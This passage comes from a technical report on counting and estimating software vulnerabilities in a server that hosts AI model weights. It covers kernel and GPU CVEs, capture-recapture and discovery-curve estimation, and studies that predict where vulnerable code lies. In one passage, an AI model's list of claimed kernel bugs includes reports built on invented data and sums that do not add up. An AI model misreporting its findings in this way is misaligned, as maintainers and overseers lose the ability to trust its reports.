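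Nobody has published the share of the 9,787 CVEs that AI tools first found. TechSpot writes that AI caught most of the bugs in recent releases but gives no count. In July, SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) still treated the connection between AI tools and the CVEs as speculation.

The number of flaws that an AI model claims to have found is a poor substitute for that share. Kroah-Hartman examined a claim that Anthropic's Mythos model had found 79 kernel vulnerabilities. As Rupture Brief Tech tells it, 24 of the reports contained nothing beyond a crash, 14 described things that weren't bugs, 15 described bugs that developers had already fixed, and 3 rested on invented data. Another 26 were real and still open. After removing duplicates and cases that the kernel doesn't treat as security problems, such as those that need a malicious disk image, Kroah-Hartman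 was left with 10 fixes. (The categories add up to 82, an error that he blamed on the models' arithmetic.)

The pace may not last. In July, Kroah-Hartman expected that working through the flaws AI was finding would take at least 18 months. By November, Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). If he is right, the counts for later versions will fall, and it would be just as wrong to conclude from that fall that developers are writing better code.

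NVIDIA's count rose faster than the kernel's. Excluding vGPU flaws, it went from 13 in May to 98 in September. Those two bulletins were 134 days apart, compared with 111 days for each earlier pair, so the longer gap explains little of the increase. Neither Security NEXT nor HardverFokusz.hu reports any explanation from the company. TechRadar notes that NVIDIA credited outside researchers at Seoul National University and the security company Binarly with finding the May flaws, but that credit is no evidence of what tools they used.

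AI tools are a plausible cause here too, since NVIDIA's engineers can run them on source code that outsiders don't have. The company may also have started publishing CVEs for the kind of minor flaws it once fixed without one. The totals don't distinguish between these two causes.

### The dispute over high counts

Kroah-Hartman defends the kernel's CVE count as the result of open reporting. The project can't know whether a bug matters to a phone, a laptop or a supercomputer, so it publishes every fix that might matter, and users can discard what doesn't apply to them. On this view, a project with a low count may be less thorough. Wheeler (2026), who works for the Linux Foundation but doesn't help assign the kernel's CVEs, argued similarly on the mailing list that it is right to assign a CVE when nobody can be certain that a bug is harmless.

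When a journalist asked Kroah-Hartman whether Linux security problems were getting worse, he replied "Maybe? It's hard to tell" and called the recent flaws very minor, according to *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend* (2026).

His critics object that the few serious flaws are hard to find among the rest. Schaumann, who is responsible for security architecture at the internet company Akamai, argued that nobody can prioritise 432 changes one by one. He would like to avoid the problem by updating every machine each week, but large organisations often can't. Gutmann (2026) asked whether the kernel's policy amounts to "malicious compliance", meaning that the project follows the rules of the CVE system so literally that the system stops being useful.

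Alsawaf (2026), in another message titled *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, put the objection to a test. A kernel developer at the Linux vendor CIQ, he used several of Anthropic's Claude models to sort all 481 kernel CVEs from the first three weeks of July:

| Stage | CVEs examined | CVEs set aside |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the record's basic data | 481 | 214 |
| Reading the change to the source code | 267 | 204 |
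| Analysing whether an attacker could exploit the flaw | 63 | 36 |
| Trying to refute each remaining finding | 27 | 18 |

Nine flaws remained, just under 2% of the total, and Alsawaf considered none of them an emergency for Linux users in general. The sorting cost about $192. It required asking a model more than once, because later stages overturned two findings that earlier ones had rated as serious.

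Many of the CVEs he set aside concern hardware that the example server doesn't have, such as AMD and Intel graphics chips, Bluetooth and 32-bit Arm processors. Matching files would remove most of these without AI.

One of the nine is in netfs, kernel code that some network file systems share, and could let a malicious file server run code in the kernel of a machine that reads from it. Many operators load weights over a network. The storage software handles only encrypted weights, so it isn't on the list of trusted components. But an attacker who controlled the storage could use this flaw to take over the host kernel and read the weights after decryption. The flaw affects only hosts that run Linux 6.12 or later and use one of those file systems.

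Alsawaf's work therefore supports both sides. Someone can find the few important flaws with little effort, but only by examining how the server is set up. A total of 481 does not show that this flaw is present.

### Why closed firmware can look clean

None of the 21 descriptions in the October 2025 and May 2026 bulletins mentions firmware. A table based on them would show zero CVEs for the GPU firmware, next to thousands for the host kernel, although the firmware probably has one to three million lines of code and controls access to the GPU's memory.

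A CVE requires both a flaw and somebody who finds it. Suppose two components have 100 flaws each, and researchers have searched 60% of one and 2% of the other equally well. The first will have about 60 CVEs and the second about two. These numbers are invented, but the GPU firmware is clearly closer to the second case. Anyone can run an AI tool on the kernel's source code, but a researcher studying the firmware has to work from machine instructions without function names. Some parts of the firmware may also be compressed or encrypted.

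Outsiders also can't check whether NVIDIA has announced everything it fixed. Every kernel fix is public, and a user who notices a fix without a CVE number can request one. A new firmware file may contain fixes that NVIDIA hasn't announced.

This firmware is likely to have flaws, because much of it is code that used to run in the host driver, and moving code to another processor doesn't remove its bugs. The September 2026 bulletin includes firmware flaws, so the earlier count of zero reflected which flaws people had found and which ones NVIDIA had described as firmware flaws. The GSP firmware comes with the driver, so NVIDIA may also attribute some of its flaws to the "display driver".

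Secrecy also slows attackers, but a state or a well-funded criminal group can afford to reverse-engineer firmware and has no reason to request a CVE for the vulnerabilities it finds.

### CVE counts for the example server

Only two of the nine components, the host kernel and the GPU kernel driver, have a usable vulnerability count. Counting vulnerabilities in the other seven requires the same procedure, starting from the records of each component's maker or project.

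| Component | CVEs | Period and filter |
|---|---|---|
| Inference program | Not counted | SGLang's own records; Triton's bulletins don't apply |
| CUDA libraries | Not counted | Flaws in libcuda may be among those in the driver bulletins |
| Container runtime | Not counted | Docker and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit need separate searches |
| Host kernel | 9,787, or roughly 1,000 for this server | Fixes from 2026, up to 30 November; the lower figure uses Kroah-Hartman's 10% |
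| GPU kernel driver | Roughly 80 to 105, including some firmware flaws | Linux, without vGPU; bulletins of October 2025 and January, May and September 2026; mostly estimated |
| GPU firmware | Some, number not separated | None named in October 2025 or May 2026; part of the driver's figure for September 2026 |
| Boot firmware | Not counted | Depends on the server's maker |
| Baseboard management controller | Not counted | NVIDIA has separate bulletins for DGX and HGX servers |
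| Network cards | Not counted for the firmware | Flaws in their Linux drivers are part of the kernel's figure |

The driver's range depends mainly on the estimate for September. Without that estimate, the four bulletins contain at least 15 and at most 118 Linux driver flaws. An operator can narrow this range by identifying which of the 98 entries in the September bulletin are Linux driver flaws, and should also check NVIDIA's list for driver bulletins published between these four dates.

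The kernel's count of roughly 1,000 is about ten times the driver's, but the kernel team counts every fix that might matter, while NVIDIA counts the flaws it chooses to announce. The difference could come from the code, the two counting policies or how hard people have searched, and the totals alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

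## Estimating how many flaws remain undiscovered

A thief can also use flaws that have no CVE, so the owner of the weights would like to know how many flaws the software contains in total.

The number of flaws found depends on how many exist, how much effort people put into searching and how hard each flaw is to find. In the simplest model, all *N* flaws are equally hard to find, and searchers who spend effort *E* find about *N*(1 − e^(−*hE*)) of them, where *h* measures how easy each flaw is to find. A low count can therefore mean few flaws or, as with the GPU firmware, little searching.

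Nobody can observe *N* directly, so researchers estimate it from the size of the code, from the overlap between separate searches, or from how discoveries slow down over time.

### Code size times vulnerability density

Vulnerability density is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand or per million lines of code. Multiplying it by a component's line count gives an estimate of the flaws in that component. Choosing a density is hard because published values differ greatly, even for similar languages.

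*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. The code that was new in each version had between 0 and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, with an average of 6.6. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives a historical density of about 1,000 per million lines for Android's C and C++ code, counting only memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write memory it shouldn't. Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022) had already reported more than 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines for many of Android's C and C++ components.

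Applied to the example server, the two densities give very different estimates:

| Component | Lines | Flaws at OpenBSD's average | Flaws at Android's C and C++ density | Published so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host kernel, code in use | 1.5 million | 10 | 1,500 | Roughly 1,000, fixed in 2026 |
| GPU kernel driver | 0.94 million | 6 | 940 | Roughly 80 to 105 since October 2025 |
| GPU firmware | 1 to 3 million | 7 to 20 | 1,000 to 3,000 | Some, number not separated |

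The OpenBSD density is clearly too low for this server. In about a year, developers fixed far more flaws in the kernel and the driver than that density predicts for all of their code. For the Linux driver, NVIDIA's four bulletins contain at least 15 flaws, more than twice the predicted 6. But the Android density isn't an upper limit. The kernel's fixes from 2026 alone amount to about 650 per million lines in use, although the kernel team's broad CVE policy raises that figure.

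These densities differ so much partly because they count flaws found rather than flaws present. Ozment and Schechter expected their figures to rise as people reported more flaws. They also counted closely related flaws found within a few days of each other as one. The highest density, 33, belongs to the version that introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys. Ozment and Schechter suspect that more people look for flaws in such security software. A density can also change while the code stays nearly the same, as when the number of CVEs fixed per Linux release tripled in 2026.

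### Rust against C and C++

The compiler for the Rust programming language rejects most code that could misuse memory. Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, a density 5,000 times lower than in Android's C and C++ code.

The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about 5 million lines of code, an image library buffer overflow that Google fixed before release. With only one flaw, the rate is very uncertain. If flaws occur independently, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005 to 1.1 flaws per million lines. Even the upper end is about 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

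About 4% of Android's Rust, or roughly 200,000 lines, is "unsafe" code, which the compiler checks less strictly. If those lines were as dangerous as C, they should have produced about 200 memory-safety flaws, but Google has found one in all of its Rust code. Most of that code is only a few years old, so researchers have had less time to search it. That may explain part of the difference, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

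A line of Rust is therefore far less likely to contain a memory-safety flaw than a line of C, so a line count that adds the two together is misleading. The Linux kernel and NVIDIA's open driver are mostly C. If NVIDIA could rewrite its driver's 0.94 million lines in Rust and match the flaw density of Android's Rust code, the expected number of memory-safety flaws would fall from about 940 to less than one.

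Other kinds of flaw would remain. If a driver doesn't check whether a program may access a region of GPU memory, the program can read the weights there without corrupting any memory, and Rust's compiler wouldn't detect the missing check. Memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, according to Vander Stoep, so the density for Rust leaves out the kinds of flaw that now make up most of the total.

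### Capture and recapture

Biologists estimate how many frogs live in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, then later catching frogs again and counting how many are marked. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains this method to security engineers, who can use it to estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered in a program without knowing how many lines of code it has.

Suppose two teams search the same software independently. If one finds *n*₁ flaws, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* of these are found by both, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. For example, team A finds 60 flaws, team B finds 50, and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found one in six of team A's flaws. If it also found one in six of the flaws that team A missed, its 50 flaws are one sixth of the total, so the total is 300. The teams found 100 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated 200 undiscovered.

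A small overlap makes the estimate unreliable. Chance alone could easily produce an overlap of 6 or 14 flaws, which would change the estimated total to 500 or 214. Geer recommends a corrected formula, (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1, which gives 282 for the original overlap.

The method also assumes that the population doesn't change between the two catches and that every frog is equally likely to be caught. The teams can meet the first condition by searching the same version of the software and not sharing their findings until both have finished. They can't meet the second, because some flaws are much easier to find than others.

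Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, and each of two teams finds half of the easy flaws and 1% of the hard ones, or 59 in all. The teams have about 25 easy flaws in common and almost certainly no hard ones, so the formula estimates a total of 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139. Together they have found about 93 different flaws, so they would think that about 46 remained when the true number was about 907.

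Two teams that use the same AI model have a similar problem, because they probably overlook the same flaws. If each team finds 60 flaws and 55 are on both lists, the estimated total is about 65. The teams have already found 65 between them, so the estimated number remaining is about zero, however many flaws the model cannot find.

Using different models helps only if they are about equally capable. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 12 closed Windows components. The best model found 116 flaws, while three others found between 13 and 19 each. If a weak model found 15 flaws and the best one had already found 14 of them (an overlap invented for this example), the estimated total would be 124, but the overlap would show only that the best model finds easy flaws.

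The models overlooked different flaws. For 77 of 110 findings of previously unknown flaws, another model had inspected the same function by the same point in its search but never reported a flaw there. So one model's failure to find a flaw in a function is weak evidence that the function is safe.

Errors in counting the overlap can also push the estimate too high. The teams have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Kim and colleagues treat them as one if a single minimal fix would stop both, and an AI judge applying that rule correctly sorted 48 reports into ten known bugs. A common shortcut, comparing the lists of functions active at each crash, split the same reports into 20 groups. Two teams relying on that shortcut would miss some of their shared flaws and overestimate the total. *MobileCybench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mobile apps, points out that outsiders can also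 miss overlap because they can't see other people's private reports to developers.

### Fitting a curve to discoveries

Geer also describes a method that needs only one team. The team searches for a fixed time, removes the flaws it finds, and later searches again for the same length of time. Suppose it finds and fixes 60 flaws in one month and 45 in the next with the same effort. The second count is a quarter lower than the first, so the first month's work removed about a quarter of the flaws. The program therefore had about 240 flaws at the start, and about 135 remain after the second month.

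A discovery curve extends this calculation to many periods. In one common version, the Goel-Okumoto model, people find flaws at a rate of *Nbe*^(−*bt*), where *N* is the number of flaws at the start, *t* is time and *b* is the rate at which they find each remaining flaw. An analyst fits *N* and *b* to the dates of past discoveries. The estimate of *N* depends on how quickly the discovery rate falls, and if the rate doesn't fall, the model gives no finite estimate.

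In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (workshop paper 2004, article 2005), Rescorla could not rule out that the rate of vulnerability discovery stays constant for long periods. According to Ozment and Schechter's summary, Rescorla found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0, and the decline for the Linux distribution Red Hat 6.2 had other possible explanations.

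This led Rescorla to doubt whether publishing flaws does any good. Attackers can learn about a flaw from its publication while many machines are still unpatched. Publication is worthwhile only if *p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub, where *p* is the chance that a malicious person would otherwise find the flaw, *C*pub is the damage from attacks after publication, and *C*priv is the damage from secret attacks before it. If the two amounts of damage are equal, *p* must exceed one half. When a program has a practically unlimited number of flaws, the chance that somebody finds a particular one is far lower.

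The argument assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found. Rescorla acknowledges that if researchers found flaws in a fixed order, someone else would soon find any flaw its discoverer kept secret. The duplicate reports now reaching the Linux kernel's security list suggest that people using similar AI tools find many flaws in a similar order, which strengthens the case for publishing and fixing them.

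Ozment and Schechter tested the idea of depletion on OpenBSD. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported between May 1998 and November 2005 to the versions that introduced them. Of these, 87 were already in version 2.3, where the study began. They tracked these older flaws separately because flaws added by new code could hide a decline in the rate of discovery.

People reported 58 of the 87 known flaws in version 2.3 in the first half of the period and 28 in the second. (The halves add up to 86, one fewer than the total.) Ozment and Schechter tried seven statistical models, of which one fitted acceptably. Under that model, the rate of discovery fell from one flaw every 20 days at the start to one every 42 days at the end, and people had found an estimated 67.6% of the original flaws. On that estimate, version 2.3 had about 129 flaws, of which about 42 remained undiscovered.

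The decline is statistically significant, but Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure how many people were searching or how skilled they were. The same curve would result if researchers had lost interest in old OpenBSD code. They also sometimes had to count a bundle of fixes from an outside supplier as one vulnerability, which Ozment and Schechter say may have made the depletion look faster.

Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat. They found that for Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. A decline in fixes for either project could therefore mean fewer flaws or fewer people working on them.

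*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, but newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. The improvement may not extend to software in general. *Measuring the Occurrence of Security Bugs through Software Evolution* (XRDS) reports strong upward or downward trends in individual projects but no significant trend across projects. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, still calls it an open question whether vulnerabilities eventually run out as people find them.

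### How long flaws survive

If people find flaws slowly, each one stays usable for years. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the flaws in OpenBSD 2.3. Rescorla's models gave half-lives of between 10 months and 3.5 years for other systems. Rescorla also cites a study that put the average lifetime of bugs in the Linux and BSD kernels at 1.8 years. That study covered all bugs, and people tend to find ordinary bugs sooner than security flaws because ordinary bugs cause visible failures.

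All these lifetimes are too short because researchers can calculate them only for discovered flaws. A flaw that has gone unnoticed in the kernel for 20 years adds nothing to the average. When better tools uncover such flaws, the measured lifetime rises even though the software is no worse. Lbath and colleagues see signs of this in the 2026 records, where severe flaws at least ten years old appear several times more often than before.

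Flaws can go undiscovered for years, so code in the example server that hasn't changed in a long time may still be unsafe. NVIDIA's driver and firmware share code that supports several generations of GPU, so an old flaw in that code could affect the newest chips too.

### What mass AI searching changes

Since 2025, Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source software on a large scale, and it publishes a ledger of the results. Each entry starts as a hash, a digital fingerprint of the finding's details. Outsiders can later check that the published details match it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a count of the ledger as of 2 November 2026 by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck:

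| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The number of fixes is probably higher than 217. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how the fixes are counted. Even with 629 fixes, about seven in eight of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic has reported remain open.

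The ledger covers only part of what the models have found. Outside security companies have reviewed 6,376 of the dashboard's 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real. Applying that rate to all the candidates would overestimate the number of real flaws, at almost 36,000, because the rate counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, and the reviewed findings aren't a random sample. Maintainers can also disagree with the reviewers. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic as not being vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

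Flaw densities measured before this wave of searching are too low, and CVE counts lag behind the new findings. Anthropic's dashboard lists 230 CVE records and 5,087 reported flaws, partly because some maintainers publish other kinds of notice or fix flaws without announcing them. The ledger also widens the gap between open and closed components, because it includes two Linux kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user higher privileges and one flaw in runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, but does not cover NVIDIA's closed firmware.

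AI models can also find flaws in closed software. The agents that Kim and colleagues tested found 146 flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. But one of the models, GPT-6 Sol, found 37% fewer flaws when it didn't have function names, and NVIDIA removed function names from its 2022 firmware. The agents also had a debugger attached to a running copy of Windows, and outsiders have no comparable access to the processor that runs the GPU firmware.

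**Capture and recapture.** The ledger's 1,654 duplicates show only that Anthropic's models find some flaws more than once, although they look like the overlap that this method needs. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck instead takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first.

*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives better evidence that others find the same flaws as Anthropic. It identifies 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Estimating how many flaws remain would also require the number that everyone else had found in the same versions, which nobody has published. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. That rate is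 probably out of date now that many people run similar models on the same code.

NVIDIA could produce a usable estimate for its own driver. It would need to have two teams search the same version with equal budgets, using different but similarly capable models, and then count the flaws that both teams found, matching them by root cause. The estimate would probably still be too low, because both models would find the easy flaws first.

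Discovery curves assume that the searchers' ability stays about the same, but AI models have improved very quickly. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in one benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. An analyst who fitted a curve to discoveries from those two years would see discoveries accelerating and could not estimate the total number of flaws.

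The Windows experiment shows how much a curve depends on the searcher. Kim and colleagues gave each model a fixed budget of tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. GPT-6 Sol found 22 new flaws in the second-to-last million tokens and 43 in the last million. In that last million, Grok 4.7 found one new flaw and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found two. An analyst who saw only Grok's or DeepSeek's results would conclude that the Windows components had almost no flaws left, even though GPT-6 Sol was finding them at an increasing rate. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) describes a similar effect in older models, which typically found only three or four of the nine flaws in a file.

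*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that reports on AI searches for flaws include the number of runs, the number of failed attempts and the computing cost. With those figures, an analyst could plot discoveries against effort rather than time, and keep each model's results separate.

The ledger shows that most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still in the software, where attackers with similar models can find them too. This undermines another assumption of the curves, that finding a flaw removes it. An estimate for the server should therefore count a reported flaw as present until the operator has installed the fix.

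## Whether code size and past vulnerabilities predict new ones

The owner of the weights can't locate the flaws in a server's software from an estimate of how many remain. Researchers have tried to predict where flaws are from facts such as a file's length, how often developers changed it and whether it had flaws before. In most tests, their models did better than chance. But nearly all the tests compare files within one project, whereas the example server's inventory requires comparing whole components from different makers.

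### The question and the base rate

To test how well code size and past vulnerabilities predict new ones, a researcher starts with all the parts of a program as they were on a certain date. A part can be a source file, a compiled file or a whole component such as the GPU driver. For each part, the researcher records only facts that were known on that date, such as its line count and its past CVEs. A year later, the researcher notes which parts have had new flaws published and measures how well the earlier facts predict them.

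Those later flaws are only the ones people found. If researchers prefer to search long files, length will predict new CVEs even if long files are no more dangerous.

Most models flag some files as likely to be vulnerable. Recall is the share of vulnerable files that the model flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of safe files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are vulnerable. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all files that are vulnerable.

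Suppose 100 of 10,000 files are vulnerable, and a model has 80% recall and a 25% false-positive rate:

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 2,475 | 2,555 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 7,425 | 7,445 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 3% of the flagged files are vulnerable, because there are 99 times as many safe files as vulnerable ones. For half of the flagged files to be vulnerable at the same recall, the model could flag only 80 safe files, a false-positive rate of 0.8%.

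Precision is *rb*/(*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is the recall, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the base rate. Al Debeyan (2024) reports that vulnerable code can make up as little as 0.1% of a project. At that base rate, the same model would have a precision of 0.3%.

A file that the model flags is almost 12 times as likely to be vulnerable as one it doesn't flag. An engineer can use the flags to decide which files to read first, but a flag is very weak evidence that a particular file has a flaw.

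### Firefox and the Red Hat kernel

The recall and false-positive rate in this example are close to real results. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) tested 28 measures on the files of the Firefox web browser and of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. The measures covered a file's complexity, including its lines of code; its churn, meaning how often and how much developers changed it; and developer activity, such as how many people worked on it. In each project, fewer than 1.4% of the files were vulnerable.

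For Firefox, the study combined 34 releases into 11 groups and predicted the vulnerable files in each group from the three groups before it. It had only one release of the Red Hat kernel, so it divided the 13,568 files into ten random parts and predicted the vulnerable files in each part from the other nine. The kernel model therefore learned from flaws reported in the same years as the flaws it had to predict.

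Models that used all three kinds of measure found over 80% of the known vulnerable files in both projects and wrongly flagged under 25% of the other files. Fewer than 5% of the files they flagged were known to be vulnerable. In one Firefox release, the combined model flagged about 2,640 files, and Shin and colleagues calculate that an engineer who inspected one a day would need more than seven years. AI tools have since made reading code much less work, so a long list of false alarms is less of a burden today.

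Complexity measures alone did worse than code churn or developer activity alone. Shin and colleagues counted a prediction as successful if it had at least 70% recall and at most 25% false positives. Models using only churn or only developer activity succeeded in over half of the runs on both Firefox and the Red Hat kernel. Models using only complexity succeeded in over half of the Firefox runs but in none of the 100 kernel runs. When the researchers lowered the threshold for flagging a file, 15 of those 100 runs succeeded.

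The complexity models also reduced reading only slightly, because they mostly flagged large files. On the Red Hat kernel, an engineer checking the flagged files would have read only 7% fewer lines than by checking random files until they found the same share of the vulnerabilities. The flagged files therefore had only about 8% more vulnerabilities per line than the kernel as a whole. Models based on churn or developer activity reduced reading by over 28%, so the files they flagged had at least 39% more vulnerabilities per line.

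So large files in these projects have more flaws mainly because they have more lines. This mildly supports using line counts to estimate the total number of flaws, but it suggests that size is a poor way to identify unusually bad code.

### Windows binaries

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied the compiled files, or binaries, of Windows Vista, which had over 40 million lines of code and 66 published vulnerabilities as of April 2009. They counted a binary as vulnerable if Microsoft had changed it in a security update after release.

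Zimmermann and colleagues first ranked the binaries by each measure and compared each ranking with a ranking by number of vulnerabilities. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings, total lines of code scored 0.281. The best measure, the number of times engineers had edited the binary's source code, scored 0.292. The number of engineers who had worked on the binary and since left Microsoft scored 0.270. They call all of these effects small.

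They then trained models on two thirds of the binaries and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. Median precision (the share of flagged binaries that were vulnerable) reached 67%, but median recall (the share of vulnerable binaries that were flagged) was at best about 20%.

Firefox and the Red Hat kernel gave the opposite result, high recall with very low precision. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers set up their models. Shin and colleagues discarded safe files from the training data until it held equal numbers of safe and vulnerable files, and a model trained this way flags many more files. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the true proportions and flagged a binary only if its estimated chance of being vulnerable was at least 50%. Moving such a threshold trades recall against precision, so neither number means much without the other.

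Another of their models used only the list of other binaries that each binary depends on. It doubled the median recall to 40%, with a precision of 60%. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that dependencies indicate what a program does. For example, programs that connect to the internet share certain dependencies and are more likely to have vulnerabilities.

Exposure to outside input may predict vulnerabilities better than code size does. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015) used crash records from Windows 8, which list the functions that were active when a program failed. The 48.4% of binaries that appeared in these records contained 94.6% of the known vulnerabilities, which is nearly 19 times as many per binary as in the rest. Part of this gap may arise because heavily used code crashes more often and attracts more researchers.

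### Mozilla and past vulnerabilities

In *Predicting Vulnerable Software Components* (2007), Neuhaus, Zimmermann and colleagues studied the code of Mozilla, the project that produces Firefox. They combined each source file with its header to get 10,452 small components, of which 424, or 4%, had needed a security fix by January 2007. Unlike the other studies, theirs found no relation between complexity and the number of vulnerabilities.

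Neuhaus and colleagues found that a component's vulnerabilities correlated with the headers it includes and the functions it calls. Of the 14 components that included the header nsNodeUtils.h, 13 had needed security fixes. A model trained on such patterns had about 45% recall and 70% precision over 40 random splits. They also report that the model's top 30 components contained 82% of all vulnerabilities, but this overstates the result, because their formula compares the model's 30 choices with the best possible 30 rather than with every vulnerability in the code.

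In the same study, Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the number of past vulnerability reports is a poor predictor of new vulnerabilities, contrary to common belief. Of the 424 vulnerable components, 292 had appeared in only one security advisory and 132 in two or more.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Vulnerabilities are rare, so a component with one past flaw can be far more likely than average to have another and still usually not have one. Their own later data show this. Between January and July 2007, developers made security fixes to 149 components:

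| Before January 2007 | Components | Fixed by July 2007 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a security fix | 424 | 81 | 19% |
| Had none | 10,028 | 68 | 0.7% |

Components with a past vulnerability were about 28 times as likely to need a fix in the next half-year. A list of those components would have had 54% recall and 19% precision. Unlike the random splits, this test uses earlier events to predict later ones.

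Neuhaus and colleagues emphasise that the list would still have missed 68 components. The list also doesn't show why the same components needed fixes again. Their code may be worse, or developers who fix one flaw may look for others nearby. The reason matters little for deciding where to look next within Mozilla, but a great deal for comparing two products, because one may get more attention than the other.

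### Predictions without knowledge of the future

Many studies train their models on information that nobody would have had at the time of the prediction. For example, a researcher working in 2015 might train a model to make predictions for 2012. If a developer introduced a flaw in 2010 and somebody found it in 2014, the researcher marks the file as vulnerable from 2010 onward, even though everybody in 2012 would have considered it safe.

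Sellitto, Sheykina and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study on the Performance of Vulnerability Prediction Models*, describe how Jimenez and co-authors measured this error in 2019. That team tested models on Linux, the encryption library OpenSSL and the network analyser Wireshark, first with full hindsight and then with only the vulnerabilities known at each date. They used a score that is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for chance:

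| Project | With hindsight | With only what people knew |
|---|---|---|
| Linux | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| OpenSSL | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Wireshark | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Linux scored best with hindsight but worst without it. Sellitto and colleagues repeated the comparison on two web applications, phpMyAdmin and Moodle, using a model based on twelve measures of the source code. The model's performance also dropped considerably without hindsight.

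A test can also mislead by leaving out most of the safe code. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) examines models that predict whether a commit introduces a vulnerability. Earlier studies tested such models only on commits that introduced or fixed vulnerabilities, so about half of the test cases were vulnerable. The full history of Linux has about 217 safe commits for each vulnerable one.

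Nguyen and colleagues tested eight models on over a million commits from Linux and the video software FFmpeg. Their score is roughly the average precision over all possible thresholds, so random guessing scores about the same as the base rate:

| Test | Average of the models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, vulnerability-related commits only | 0.805 | About 0.53 |
| Linux, all commits | 0.016 | About 0.005 |
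| FFmpeg, all commits | 0.091 | About 0.06 |

The score fell from 0.805 to 0.016, while the score for guessing fell by a factor of more than 100. On all Linux commits, the average model still scored about three and a half times as high as guessing. JIT-Fine, the best existing model on the smaller set, scored 0.005, no better than chance. Nguyen and colleagues also tried five standard methods for dealing with rare cases, but none helped.

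The records behind all these studies also contain errors. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) found that between 20% and 71% of the vulnerability labels in real-world datasets were wrong. Researchers also have to treat a file as safe if nobody has found a flaw in it yet, so some of the files counted as false positives in the older kernel studies probably had undiscovered flaws. Researchers could now use the kernel's CVE records from 2026 to check which of those files did.

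### Language models and simple code metrics

Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, compared language models with 23 metrics that a short program can compute, such as the number of local variables, loops and pointer operations in a function. They used 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable, from 755 open-source projects. They trained the models on older commits and tested them on newer ones.

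The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high:

| Method | F1 score, percent |
|---|---|
| UniXcoder, the best language model | 20.7 |
| All 23 code metrics | 20.3 |
| Best conventional code-checking tool | 14.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.3 |
| Random guessing | 4.4 |

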